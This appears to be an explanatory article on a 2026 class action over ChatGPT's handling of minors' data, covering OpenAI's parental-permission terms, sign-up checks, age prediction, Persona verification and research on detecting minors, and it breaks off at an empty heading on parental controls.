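# ChatGPT's parental-permission rule and its age checks in the October 2026 lawsuit over minors' data

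## What does the lawsuit allege?

*Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* is a proposed class action about the personal information children give to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. A mother in Hawaii filed it on 13 October 2026 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California (case number 3:26-cv-11781). She is suing under the pseudonym Jane Doe on behalf of her 12-year-old daughter and 16-year-old son.

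OpenAI's terms of use bar children under 13 from ChatGPT and require users under 18 to have a parent's or guardian's permission. The mother alleges that OpenAI never asks a parent for that permission, but still collected sensitive information from her children and used it to train its AI models. She also alleges that ChatGPT kept discussing personal matters with her daughter after the girl twice said she was 12. OpenAI disputes the claims, and no court had ruled on them when Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Federal Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026) appeared the day after the filing.

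*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists 13 complaints against the company from 13 and 14 October, eight of them from state attorneys general. *Doe* is the only one in federal court. The states' suits deal mainly with physical harm and OpenAI's claims about safety, while *Doe* has a narrower subject, data and who agreed to provide it.

### Parties, class and relief

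The complaint calls the daughter MC1 and the son MC2. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation (formerly OpenAI, Inc.), OpenAI Group PBC, OpenAI Holdings and OpenAI OpCo, which all belong to the same organisation. Yetter Coleman, Umberg/Zipser, Sheeren Law and EdTech Law Center represent the family.

The mother wants to sue on behalf of many more people than her own two children. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs* reports the plaintiffs' claim that data from millions of young users is at issue. The class definition quoted by Bot Mutiny would cover everyone in the United States who clicked "Continue" on ChatGPT's terms while under 18 and then gave OpenAI at least one token of data through ChatGPT, from November 2022 onward. A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, usually a word or part of a word, so a single short message would be enough.

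The class is very broad. Membership depends on a person's age at the time of the click, so someone who signed up at 17 in November 2022 would still belong to it today as an adult of 20 or 21. The class also includes minors who entered a false age, such as a 14-year-old boy who claimed to be 30, and teenagers whose parents knew about the account and approved of it.

The plaintiffs ask the court to declare that OpenAI's method of obtaining parental consent has no legal effect and that the terms of use are void for minors, meaning the terms never bound them. They also seek restitution, which would return to the children what OpenAI gained at their expense. As alternatives, they propose a constructive trust, under which OpenAI would hold the gains for the children's benefit, or disgorgement, the surrender of profits. They also seek punitive damages and attorneys' fees, and they demand a jury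 trial.

The plaintiffs' most unusual request is for an equity stake in OpenAI, or the stake's cash value, proportional to the number of tokens each child contributed. They compare OpenAI to a thief who turns stolen grapes into wine and must then pay for the wine.

The lawsuit was still at its earliest stage on 13 October, when Blanco (2026) reports in *Demanda contra OpenAI* that it had no judge and the court had certified no class. To certify a class, a judge must decide that one lawsuit can fairly settle the claims of everyone in the group. Until then, the suit belongs only to two children, and other families have nothing to claim.

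### The two children's chats

MC1 began using ChatGPT in February 2026. At first she asked for dinner ideas and help with homework. Over the following months, the plaintiffs allege, she moved on to questions about her health, looks and feelings.

The exchange most relevant to the question of age is one that Blanco retells from CNET's report on the complaint. MC1 asked why everything now made her angry, especially when her mother asked her to do things. ChatGPT thanked her for the information, said that being 12 added important context, and offered possible reasons. If the complaint reproduces the exchange accurately, the system used her age to shape its answer, and the conversation continued.

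Drawing on the San Francisco Chronicle, Maxwell (2026) reports in *Hawaii Mother Sues OpenAI Over Children's Data* that MC1 then shared selfies because she was worried about acne. She also asked about her cheeks and what a normal weight was for her age.

The lawsuit alleges that MC2 started using ChatGPT in January 2026, a month before his sister. He allegedly asked it for help with schoolwork and advice about relationships, and sent it pictures of himself and the places around him. Nothing in the reported allegations suggests that he told ChatGPT his age, and his part in the case does not depend on his having done so. At 16, he is old enough to use the service under OpenAI's terms with a parent's permission, but his sister is too young to use it even with permission.

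### How the product allegedly draws children out

The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI built ChatGPT to elicit personal information from children, including photos, voice recordings, and details about health, family and friends. According to Maxwell, they point to several features that work together.

ChatGPT's memory feature carries details from one conversation into later ones, so a child who mentions a worry once can get answers that take it into account weeks later. Follow-up questions at the end of a reply invite another message, and people naturally reveal a little more when asked about themselves. ChatGPT also mirrors the user's way of writing, which can make an exchange feel like a chat with a friend of the same age. According to Blanco, the complaint also cites the chatbot's flattery and its use of the first person. The plaintiffs further allege that OpenAI uses what the children typed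 and uploaded to train its models and, through the memory feature, to build a profile of each child.

The plaintiffs will need evidence from inside the company to show that OpenAI designed memory and follow-up questions to extract data from children. These features plausibly lead people to disclose more, but they are also useful to adults, and to a child who wants help with fractions, since a good tutor remembers last week's mistakes and asks questions.

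Bot Mutiny reports that the complaint supports this claim by quoting Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that people tell ChatGPT the most personal things in their lives, and that young people especially use it as a therapist or life coach. The remark is good evidence that OpenAI's leadership knew what young users were confiding, but much weaker evidence of why the company built the product as it did.

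The allegation about consent is simpler and easier to test. The plaintiffs say that a child can open an account by giving a name, claiming to be at least 13 and clicking "Continue", and that OpenAI never contacts a parent. Maxwell quotes a statement by Paul Yetter, the family's lead attorney, that OpenAI "treats a child clicking a 'Continue' button as proof" of a parent's consent.

### Gaps in the story

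The press accounts omit several facts that would help in judging MC1's case. Neither Maxwell nor Bot Mutiny reports the age she entered when she signed up. If sign-up works as the plaintiffs describe, she must have claimed to be 13 or older, because a truthful answer would have stopped her. But OpenAI's systems should have treated her quite differently from the first day depending on whether she entered 13 or 33.

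It is also unclear whether her account had any protections for teenagers. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, its version for users who say they are under 18 or who it estimates are. By then, MC1 had been using ChatGPT for about six months. Without dates for the individual chats, nobody outside the case can tell whether the exchange about her anger, or the selfies, came before or after the launch. An exchange from September would be more serious for OpenAI than one from March, which would be little evidence of how the teen version works.

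Maxwell and Bot Mutiny do not report whether the mother knew that her children were using ChatGPT, or whether she had told her son that he could. This may not matter to the plaintiffs' theory, which is about how OpenAI obtains consent, but it would help explain what went wrong in this household. The published chats are excerpts selected by the plaintiffs' lawyers, as is normal in a complaint.

### OpenAI's response

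OpenAI told the press that it strongly disagrees with the suit, which it called "misguided", and pointed to its protections for younger users (Arntz, 2026, *OpenAI sued over children safety and data use*). The court documents that Bot Mutiny reviewed on 14 October included no answer from the company.

Some news coverage mixes this reply with OpenAI's response to the eight states' suits, which became public a day later. According to *'OpenAI is hurting kids'* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company was answering the states when it said no system is perfect and cited its measures for teenagers. OpenAI has also argued that lawsuits and criticism could push teenagers toward AI services with fewer protections. That may be a fair point about safety, but it does not address the mother's main allegation, which is that nobody asked her whether her children could use ChatGPT at all. Protections for younger users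 mostly govern what happens once a child is already in a chat.

### Knowing a user's age and having a parent's consent

Age checks and parental consent are separate problems, though discussions of children's accounts often treat them as one. Much of the dispute is hard to follow without this distinction.

A *self-declared age* is the unconfirmed age or birth date that a user types in. *Age assurance* is the general term for methods of establishing how old a user is. These include age verification, which confirms an age from evidence such as a government identity document, and facial age estimation, in which software estimates a person's age from a picture of their face. OpenAI also relies on age prediction, in which a model infers from account signals and patterns of use whether someone is probably under 18.

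OpenAI's terms require users under 18 to have *parental permission* but do not specify how anyone is to show it. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) sets a stricter standard, *verifiable parental consent*, under which a service must take reasonable steps to make sure that a parent has agreed. COPPA covers only children under 13, so it would not help MC2, and the *Doe* plaintiffs do not rely on it. According to Blanco, their case rests on California's rules about contracts with minors, and on no privacy or consumer statute.

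*Parental controls* are settings that a parent can manage after linking their account to a teenager's. A parent who has done this evidently knows that the teenager uses ChatGPT, and arguably accepts it. But the controls are meant for supervision, and they do not record a parent's agreement to the terms or to the use of a child's data. They also have no effect for families that have never set them up.

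The two children in the case show why the distinction between checking a user's age and getting a parent's permission matters. If OpenAI had checked MC2's passport when he signed up, it would have known that he was 16 but not whether his mother consented. For MC1, an accurate age check would have settled the matter, because under OpenAI's terms no parent can give permission for a 12-year-old. The permission rule also depends on the age check in practice. Even a careful procedure for asking parents would miss a child who claims to be 25, because she would not be identified as needing permission.

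The plaintiffs' class claim is only about consent. They argue that the California rule they invoke imposes strict liability, so OpenAI would be liable regardless of what it knew or believed about a user's age. On that theory, the class could win without MC1's two statements that she was 12. Those statements are relevant to OpenAI's other rule, the minimum age of 13, and to what the company does when a conversation contradicts the age on the account.

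## What does the parental-permission rule require, and what is checked at sign-up?

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which took effect on 1 January 2026, sets two age rules in one clause. Users must be "at least 13 years old" or have reached the age at which their country lets them consent to using the services. Users under 18 must also have their "parent or legal guardian's permission to use the Services". The clause does not define permission, require it in writing or explain how a parent can give it.

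That wording still applied when the mother sued. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, has the same text in its *OpenAI Terms of Use* record on 5 and 21 October 2026, before and after the filing, and lists no change. OpenAI's *Service terms*, which cover particular features, are dated 13 November but add nothing about age or parents.

OpenAI's terms of 11 December 2024 contained the same two-sentence clause as the 2026 terms. The proposed class goes back to November 2022, so its earliest members may have signed up under different wording.

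### Three versions of the rule

In *Is ChatGPT safe for all ages?*, a help page written partly for teachers, OpenAI states the rule more strictly. It requires that "children ages 13 to 18 obtain parental consent before using ChatGPT". This wording makes explicit that consent must come before use, and it uses "consent", the plaintiffs' term, rather than "permission". The age range is imprecise, because read literally it includes 18-year-olds, who don't need permission under the terms.

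The help page is probably not part of the contract, because the terms include a clause making them the entire agreement, apart from any service-specific terms. The page could still help the plaintiffs. According to Bot Mutiny, they say in their complaint that OpenAI acknowledges it needs parental consent. The help page supports that claim better than the terms do.

OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which cover the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, repeat the age and permission rules and add that a minor must ask the parent to "read these Terms with you". Only this version calls for a parent to see the contract. A father in Hawaii who tells his son that he can use ChatGPT for homework has satisfied the American rule, even if he never learns that OpenAI may train its models on the conversations.

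All three versions make the minor responsible for obtaining permission, and OpenAI does not promise in any of them to check that the minor did.

### Which rule applies to which child

Under the permission rule, whether MC2's account complied with the terms depends on whether his mother had told him he could use ChatGPT. Because that conversation would have taken place within the family, perhaps at dinner, OpenAI's records would look the same whether or not it happened.

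MC1 was below the minimum age, so her account was not allowed even if her mother gave permission. According to the help page, children under 13 can benefit from ChatGPT in education only if an adult does the typing.

OpenAI's other commitment about children of MC1's age is in its *US privacy policy*, last updated on 18 May 2026, which states that the company does not knowingly collect personal data from children under 13. Anyone who believes a child under 13 has provided data can email the company, which promises to investigate and delete the data "if appropriate". This procedure works only if an adult notices the account and knows where to write.

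### What OpenAI asks for, and what it confirms

To open an account, a user first needs an email address or a phone number. OpenAI is gradually letting new users in the United States and India sign up with a phone number alone, according to its *How to change the phone number associated with your account*. They can add an email address later, and OpenAI's *Phone only signups* says they can then log in through Google, Apple or Microsoft.

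The user also supplies a name and a date of birth. The privacy policy lists both among the information OpenAI collects when someone creates an account, and OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* refers to the birth date given at sign-up. The plaintiffs say the last step is clicking "Continue".

OpenAI's documentation doesn't describe any check of the name or birth date when someone creates an ordinary American account. A working phone number shows only that someone can receive messages on it, which many ten-year-olds can do. The terms require users to give accurate information and allow OpenAI to suspend or delete the account of anyone who breaches them. A child who enters a false birth date therefore breaches the terms, but OpenAI can't act on this until it finds out. It uses an age-prediction model to look for such cases after sign-up.

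In *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*, OpenAI says it requires age verification in certain locations to comply with the law. The only one it names is Italy, where users may have to give a live selfie, a government identity document or both to Persona, the outside company that runs the check.

### The complaint's account beside OpenAI's

According to the complaint, users sign up by giving a name, claiming to be at least 13 and clicking "Continue". OpenAI's documentation largely agrees, though it adds contact details, which don't indicate age. The important difference is that OpenAI refers to a date of birth, while the plaintiffs refer to a statement of being at least 13.

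The two descriptions may be of the same screen, since a boy who enters a birth date in 2010 has in effect claimed to be over 13. But if that date is real, OpenAI also knows that he needs a parent's permission, which it could not tell if he had only confirmed that he was at least 13.

On this point, OpenAI's own account of sign-up is more awkward for the company than the plaintiffs' version. If MC2 typed his true birth date in January 2026, OpenAI had the one fact it needed to apply its permission rule to him. It was already using stated ages for another purpose, to adjust what teenagers saw. OpenAI explained that month, in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), that teenagers who gave an age under 18 at sign-up automatically received extra safeguards against sensitive content.

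The documentation does not describe OpenAI asking for a parent's name or email address, or sending a parent a message. Help pages can omit steps, so this is weaker evidence than a recording of the sign-up screens would be. But if OpenAI did contact parents, it would have good reason to say so, particularly on pages meant to reassure them. A parent can link accounts with their child later, but the privacy policy presents this as the family's choice, and either the parent or the child can undo it.

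OpenAI involves parents in one narrow situation, when it has deactivated the account of a user aged 13 to 17 for missing Italy's verification deadline. According to OpenAI's recovery instructions, a parent or guardian must then complete a check through Stripe, a payments company. This check restores access to the account but does not change the user's age status for the teen version, and the instructions do not present it as a way of agreeing to the terms. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* states that only the teenager, not a parent, can complete the ordinary Persona check.

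### Using ChatGPT by phone, without an account

OpenAI's *1-800-ChatGPT* describes an experimental service that lets people in the United States and Canada talk to ChatGPT by phone without signing up for an account. OpenAI labels the service "13+" and treats communicating with it as agreement to the terms of use.

People who call ChatGPT by phone do not enter a birth date in an account form or click "Continue". The proposed class covers people who clicked it, so a child who has only called ChatGPT is not included, although OpenAI would say that the same terms apply to calls.

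### Did sign-up change in August 2026?

Oregon has also made an allegation about parental consent, in a lawsuit against OpenAI that its attorney general, Dan Rayfield, filed in Multnomah County Circuit Court on 17 November 2026 (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Launches "Keeping Kids Safe" Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*). Nair (2026) reports in *Oregon is suing OpenAI over teen safety* that the complaint alleges OpenAI did not verify parental consent at sign-up until August 2026, although its own policies require that consent. Until then, according to the complaint, a phone number or an email address was enough to sign up. No court has ruled on the claim.

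OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), dated 18 August, describes no request for a parent's consent before a teenager can start, so it does not support the idea that the company started verifying consent that month. According to the announcement, placement in the teen version is automatic, and new teenage users see an introduction to the learning and safety features. Parents who have linked accounts get additional settings and alerts.

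Both lawsuits are also evidence against that reading. The *Doe* plaintiffs filed eight weeks after the launch and describe the click on "Continue" in the present tense. According to Nair, Oregon complains that a teenager can use the new version without a parent ever connecting to it. The state's lawyers probably chose August because the product changed then, without any change to the consent step.

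OpenAI did change how it treats a teenager whose age it knows or guesses. A 15-year-old who signs up today with her real birth date should be placed in ChatGPT for Teens from the first conversation. According to the published description, her parents still hear nothing from OpenAI unless someone in the family links the accounts.

### What the click is said to accept

OpenAI's terms state that "by using our Services, you agree to these Terms", so under that wording a user accepts them by starting to chat as well as by clicking. Whether either act binds a minor is a question of California law, and it matters to both sides because of what the terms contain.

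The terms let OpenAI use "Content" to "provide, maintain, develop, and improve" its services. Under the privacy policy, improving the services can include training the models behind ChatGPT. Content means both what the user enters and what ChatGPT produces in reply, so in MC1's case it would include the selfies she allegedly uploaded and the chatbot's answers about her skin. Users keep their ownership rights in what they enter.

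Users can opt out of training through a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". If a child never opens the settings, the terms allow OpenAI to train on her chats. Deleting the chats later may not undo this. OpenAI normally removes deleted conversations within 30 days, but its policy makes an exception for data it has already de-identified and separated from the account, if the user had allowed OpenAI to use the content to improve its models.

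The terms also restrict how a user can bring a claim. With a few exceptions, such as individual claims in a small claims court, disputes go to private arbitration, where an arbitrator makes a binding decision in place of a judge. A user can reject arbitration by filling in a form within 30 days of creating the account, though a 12-year-old is unlikely to look for it. If MC1 opened her account in February 2026, when she allegedly began using ChatGPT, her deadline passed in March.

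The terms also require users to bring claims individually, not as a class, and to give up the right to a jury trial. To the extent the law allows, they cap OpenAI's total liability at $100 or the amount the user paid over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. For a child on a free account, the cap is $100. The plaintiffs in *Doe* are asking for a class action, a jury trial and a share of the company.

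Besides the issue of model training, the plaintiffs need to defeat the contract because, if it binds the children, the case will probably go to individual arbitration and no class will form. Bot Mutiny reports that they therefore argue in the complaint that the arbitration clause is void along with the rest of the contract. Under the terms, if a court strikes down part of the arbitration provisions in a way that would permit a class action, the entire dispute-resolution section falls with it. The terms also reserve questions about enforceability and the class waiver for the state or federal courts of San Francisco, so a judge would decide those points before any arbitrator did.

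The European version of the terms places none of these limits on going to court. It has no arbitration clause and lets users sue in their local courts. Consumers in the European Economic Area can also withdraw from the contract within 14 days of accepting it.

To hold MC1 to the arbitration clause, OpenAI would have to rely on a contract whose first condition of use excludes her. MC2 fits the contract better because he was 16, an age at which OpenAI was willing to accept users, and the company could at least argue that he was responsible for getting a parent's permission.

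## How does ChatGPT estimate a user's age?

Age prediction is the main way ChatGPT can detect a child who entered a false birth date at sign-up. If the model mistakenly puts an adult in the teen version, that person can usually get out by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona. The process does not involve parents at any stage.

### From the first plan to the current rules

OpenAI announced its age-prediction plan on 16 September 2025, four months before launch. Its *Building towards age prediction* (2025) described a long-term system that would work out whether a user was over or under 18 and send minors to a version with stricter rules. The company warned that age would sometimes be hard to predict even with the most advanced systems. Until its own system was ready, it expected parental controls to be the most reliable tool for families.

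OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026. Panzer (2026), in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, reported the same day that the system would reach the EU later, "in the coming weeks", to account for regional requirements. OpenAI gave no exact date, but by November its help page on age prediction made no exception for EU users and included instructions for Italy.

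The launch of ChatGPT for Teens in August changed where users go once the system identifies them as minors. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide* that OpenAI estimates ages from factors such as the types of questions a user asks, rather than verifying them. That is accurate for most American accounts, but not for users who have gone through Persona.

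Both children in *Doe* allegedly started using ChatGPT around the time of the January rollout. Press accounts of the complaint do not report how the model classified either child, or whether it had been applied to their accounts. OpenAI may well have records of this, and the plaintiffs could request them if the case reaches discovery.

### What the model looks at

In January, OpenAI listed four kinds of signal: how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is usually active, patterns of use over time, and the user's stated age. The help page, which OpenAI updated in November, also includes the general topics the user talks about.

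OpenAI does not explain how it uses any of these signals, but some of the logic is easy to guess. An account that is unused during school hours and then used for algebra questions at four o'clock looks like a student's. An account that has existed since 2022 is less likely to belong to a 12-year-old than one opened last month.

Each of these clues can mislead. A maths teacher might also ask about algebra after school, and a teenager on summer holiday might use ChatGPT as late at night as a night-shift nurse. The model therefore has to combine many weak signals, and it has few of them when an account is new.

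The stated age is only one signal among several. The sign-up form still matters, because a boy who claims to be 30 may make the model less likely to class him as a minor. But OpenAI tells users that it can put them in the teen version even if they gave an adult's date of birth, which is the system's main advantage over the form.

### What comes out, and how it can change

OpenAI says its model estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18. Systems of this kind usually calculate a score and classify the user by whether it falls above or below a threshold. If ChatGPT works this way, the threshold determines how many minors the system misses and how many adults it restricts.

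The age prediction can change as an account builds up a history. Even an account that has been treated as an adult's for months can be moved into the teen version. OpenAI then emails the user and shows a prompt in ChatGPT offering age verification. The user can ignore both and keep using ChatGPT with the teen protections.

An account can also move from the teen version to the adult one. According to the help page, this happens if ChatGPT "determines that you are 18 or older", which the page lists separately from a verified birth date showing that the user has turned 18. So a 16-year-old whom the model correctly identified as a minor in March could apparently be back in the adult version by June without showing a document. OpenAI doesn't say how often it repeats the prediction, or whether a later one can override a user's statement that she is under 18.

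Repeating the prediction gives the system more chances to catch a minor it missed at first, but also more chances to wrongly flag an adult as a minor. If each prediction had a 5% chance of wrongly flagging an adult, independent of the others, about 40% of adults would be wrongly flagged at least once in ten predictions. The true figure should be much lower, because a person's habits are similar from month to month and the model will tend to repeat its earlier prediction. For the same reason, a teenager it misclassifies as an adult may remain misclassified.

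### The default when the system is unsure

OpenAI said in both its September 2025 plan and its January announcement that it defaults to the safer experience for under-18s when it is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information.

Taken literally, this commitment would put every new adult user in the teen version until the model had enough data to classify them as adults, because OpenAI has very incomplete information about anyone who has just opened an account. OpenAI has never said that it does this. The default probably applies only to a middle range of scores, so its value depends on how wide that range is. If only scores between 49% and 51% counted as uncertain, the default would rarely apply.

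The November help page describes what happens when the model predicts that a user may be under 18, but it does not repeat the promise about uncertain cases. That may be an omission rather than a change of policy.

The default could have mattered a good deal for MC1. Her account was new in February 2026, and her first topics allegedly included both dinner ideas, which suggest an adult, and homework, which suggests a child. If the system was unsure of her age and the default worked as OpenAI described, she should have had the safeguards for minors from the beginning.

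### What OpenAI has not published, and one reported error rate

OpenAI's announcements and help pages omit almost everything an outsider would need to judge the system. They do not describe the model's design or training data, and they do not give the threshold or the weight of each signal. Most importantly, they give no error rates, either for minors misclassified as adults or for adults misclassified as minors. On the help page, OpenAI says only that age prediction "is not perfect".

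There is a case for withholding some of this information, because a teenager who knew exactly which hours and topics the model associates with adults could imitate those patterns. But publishing an error rate would not help anyone get around the age check.

OpenAI's age-estimation technology at one point mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time, according to a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report cited in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. This is the only public figure for its error rate. The report was about "adult mode", a planned ChatGPT feature for erotic conversations that OpenAI needed to keep minors out of. OpenAI told the Journal that its algorithm performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be completely foolproof.

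News outlets report the 12% error rate differently. NDTV says it came from one stage of testing, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* qualifies it with "at times". Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* says without qualification that the feature made this mistake 12% of the time. If NDTV is right, the figure is a test result from March or earlier, and OpenAI has had most of a year to improve the model since. The figure is therefore not a reliable measure of the current error rate.

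Engadget and The Decoder both combine the 12% error rate with an estimate of 100 million under-age users a week, and conclude that millions of minors could have got into erotic chats. Multiplying the two gives 12 million, which is probably too high as a count of minors in the adult version even if the rate was right, because many teenagers give their real age at sign-up and OpenAI applies the safeguards to them on that basis. The model matters most for teenagers who lied about their age. Its error rate for that group seems more likely to be above 12% than below it, because a false adult age is one of the signals the model uses.

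The reported 12% also covers only one kind of mistake, which is treating minors as adults. A system could avoid that mistake entirely by treating everyone as a minor, so judging the figure requires knowing how many adults the same system was restricting.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented and do not describe ChatGPT. A service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100,000 belong to minors and the rest to adults. Its age-prediction system correctly identifies 90% of the minors and wrongly places 5% of the adults in the teen version. The operator is considering a stricter threshold, which would identify 95% of the minors but misplace 12% of the adults.

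| | First threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Minors in the teen version | 90,000 | 95,000 |
| Minors missed | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Adults wrongly restricted | 45,000 | 108,000 |
| Adults as a share of the teen version | 33% | 53% |

The stricter threshold halves the number of minors missed, but it also restricts another 63,000 adults, or 12 to 13 for each additional minor it catches. With this threshold, more than half of the users in the teen version are adults.

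This happens because adults greatly outnumber minors, so even a small error rate among adults produces many mistakes. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. An adult placed in the teen version loses some features until she proves her age, while a minor in the adult version may lose protections around self-harm or sexual content. Someone could reasonably accept inconveniencing a dozen adults to prevent one such case, and OpenAI has written that it puts teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict.

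The company has a commercial incentive, however, to avoid classifying adults as minors, because adults who lose features may cancel their subscriptions. Adults also notice this error and complain about it, while a 15-year-old whom the system classifies as an adult has no reason to report the mistake.

### Leaving the teen version through Persona

Users can see the age category ChatGPT has assigned them under Settings > Account > Age, but they can't edit a birth date there. If verification is available, a "Verify age" option leads to Persona.

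Persona asks for a selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. The user must take the selfie live with a phone or webcam. A document must show a full name, a date of birth and a clear photo, but the user can cover the identity number. Persona reads the birth date and checks that the selfie matches the photo, which should stop a boy from using his older brother's driving licence. A selfie without a document gives only an estimate of age from the face, which can be wrong.

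OpenAI says it never receives the selfie or the document. Persona sends OpenAI a date of birth or an age prediction, along with whether the user has verified that they are 18 or older. Persona deletes the images within seven days of verification, while OpenAI keeps the age information. Once a user has verified their age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account.

That last rule gives adults a second reason to use Persona. An adult who doesn't want a model to analyze her habits can stop this by verifying her age, if that option is available to her. To do so, she must show her face or passport to another company. She can also email OpenAI to object.

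The January announcement promised that users wrongly classified as under 18 would "always have a fast, simple way" to restore full access. The current help page makes that promise only to adults whom an updated prediction has moved out of the adult version. It tells other users to check whether verification is available, because availability varies by account. It also says that a fault in the mobile apps shows the option to people who can't use it.

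Age verification is mainly for adults whom the system has misclassified as minors. OpenAI doesn't require it of users the system already classifies as adults, and doesn't show them the "Verify age" option. If the model classifies a 14-year-old as an adult, OpenAI doesn't check the child's documents unless the law requires it, as in Italy. Elsewhere, only a later prediction can correct the mistake.

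This also limits what OpenAI can learn from Persona about the model's accuracy. When adults verify their age, OpenAI learns that the model was wrong about them. Minors whom the model mistook for adults never go through the check, so OpenAI would need another source of reliable ages to count them.

### How well can software infer age from a conversation?

OpenAI has released no test results, so the nearest evidence comes from researchers who built similar systems. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, tested whether a language model can recognise a minor who never states an age. They generated 8,328 conversations in Chinese, about half from anonymised requests for emotional support and the rest from the topics of school textbooks and adult courses. To make the adults hard to tell apart from teenagers, they included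 university students and young people with adolescent-sounding troubles.

The final test used 1,665 of these conversations, split almost evenly between minors and adults, and none contained a direct statement of age or school year. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, identified 88% of the minors when given only a detailed prompt, and 83% of the speakers it labelled as minors were minors. The researchers then added a framework that made the same model support its answer with quotations from the conversation and check that each clue was about the speaker. For example, a mother asking about her son's homework should not count as a schoolchild. This version identified 90% of the minors, and 94% of its labels were right.

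The full system missed about 80 of 833 minors, about 20 fewer than the plain prompt. It flagged about 50 of 832 adults as minors, compared with about 150 for the plain prompt, so most of the improvement came from wrongly flagging fewer adults.

The trade-off in the invented example also occurred in the experiment. When Zhang and colleagues removed the part of their system that supplied similar past cases and timing information, the system caught about 15 more minors but flagged about 66 more adults.

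The 94% precision would be lower on an ordinary service, because half of the test conversations came from minors. In the invented population, where one account in ten belongs to a minor, the same system would flag about 90,000 minors and 56,000 adults. Only 62% of the flagged accounts would belong to minors, even though the model would be just as good at telling minors from adults.

Fifty adult volunteers also tried the task on 40 of the conversations, a selection weighted towards difficult ones. They were right 72.6% of the time on average. On the borderline cases their accuracy fell to 54.8%, little better than chance, and they split 25 to 25 on two conversations. Some text doesn't contain enough information for any model to tell whether the writer is 17 or 19.

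These results apply only loosely to ChatGPT. The conversations were synthetic, and the researchers caution that they have not shown how the method performs on a real platform. Their system had no account data, whereas OpenAI can draw on months of use. When the evidence was insufficient, their system put the speaker in the adult group, but OpenAI has promised to treat such users as minors.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too much on companion chatbots, uses a simpler method. To find Reddit posts by 13- to 17-year-olds, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, rules for weighing clues. A direct statement of age was enough on its own. Without one, the rules required either a very strong sign of teenage life plus a moderate one, or at least three moderate signs, such as homework, exams or trouble with classmates. Slang and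 an emotional tone counted as weak evidence and were not enough to classify a post. The researchers treated the result as a screening label, not a verified age.

### Why a line at 18 does not find a 12-year-old

ChatGPT's age prediction estimates whether a user is under 18. It should classify both a 12-year-old and a 17-year-old as under 18, and OpenAI places accounts classified this way in ChatGPT for Teens, which it intends for people aged 13 to 17. OpenAI mentions no separate prediction for children under 13 in its published descriptions.

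The system can therefore work correctly and still leave a child on a service she is too young to use. If the model had classed MC1 as a minor in her first week, she would have received the safeguards for minors and kept chatting. To enforce its own minimum age, OpenAI would have needed a way to distinguish her from a 13-year-old.

Telling whether a user is under 13 is harder than telling whether they are under 18. Many people leave school, start work or move out around 18, which affects what they ask and when. Very little changes at 13, and children of 12 and 13 often sit in the same classroom and do the same homework. The Reddit study's rules count a mention of middle school as strong evidence that a writer is aged 13 to 17, although many 12-year-olds go to middle school too.

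Persona could in principle reveal that a user is under 13, since a passport shows a date of birth. But a 12-year-old in the teen version doesn't need to verify anything, and the help page doesn't explain what OpenAI would do if the check showed that a user was 12.

Young children often talk to AI systems instead of typing, but language models that estimate age from speech can mistake them for teenagers or adults. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that accept audio on two collections of recordings, all of children under 13. Depending on the model and test, 2.5% to 42.5% of responses put the child over 13. Every model that gave answers placed some children aged 5 to 11 over 18.

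The models were also inconsistent. Each one sometimes judged the speaker in the same recording to be under 13 on one occasion and over 18 on another. One model's yes-or-no answers about an age limit contradicted its own estimate of the child's age. Another became useless partway through testing, when its provider replaced it with a successor that refused nearly every question about age.

OpenAI does not list the sound of a user's voice among its signals, so these error rates are not direct evidence about ChatGPT. But Stewart and colleagues also conclude that anyone judging a company's claims about age checks should test the whole chain of steps, not just the model, and that does apply to ChatGPT. Its chain includes the birth date on the form, the threshold, the repeated predictions and the Persona check, which users classed as adults never see.

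## What changes on a teenager's account, and what can parents control?

OpenAI launched its parental controls on 29 September 2025, after Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They filed *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August. They allege that Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, came to confide in it, and received information about suicide methods from it before he died by suicide in April 2025. They want damages and a court order requiring OpenAI to introduce safeguards for minors.

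The Raines blame several of the features that the *Doe* plaintiffs cited a year later, including memory, flattery and human-like mannerisms. But their claims are for wrongful death and a defective product, and most of what OpenAI has built for teenagers since then is meant to prevent that kind of harm. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents the Raines with the law firm Edelson, had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California state courts before mid-October 2026. According to Bernard and Hendrix, many of these now form a single coordinated proceeding.

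OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) credits discussions with experts, the advocacy group Common Sense Media, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It does not mention the Raines. Their lawsuit probably added pressure, though OpenAI may well have started the work earlier.

### Linking and unlinking accounts

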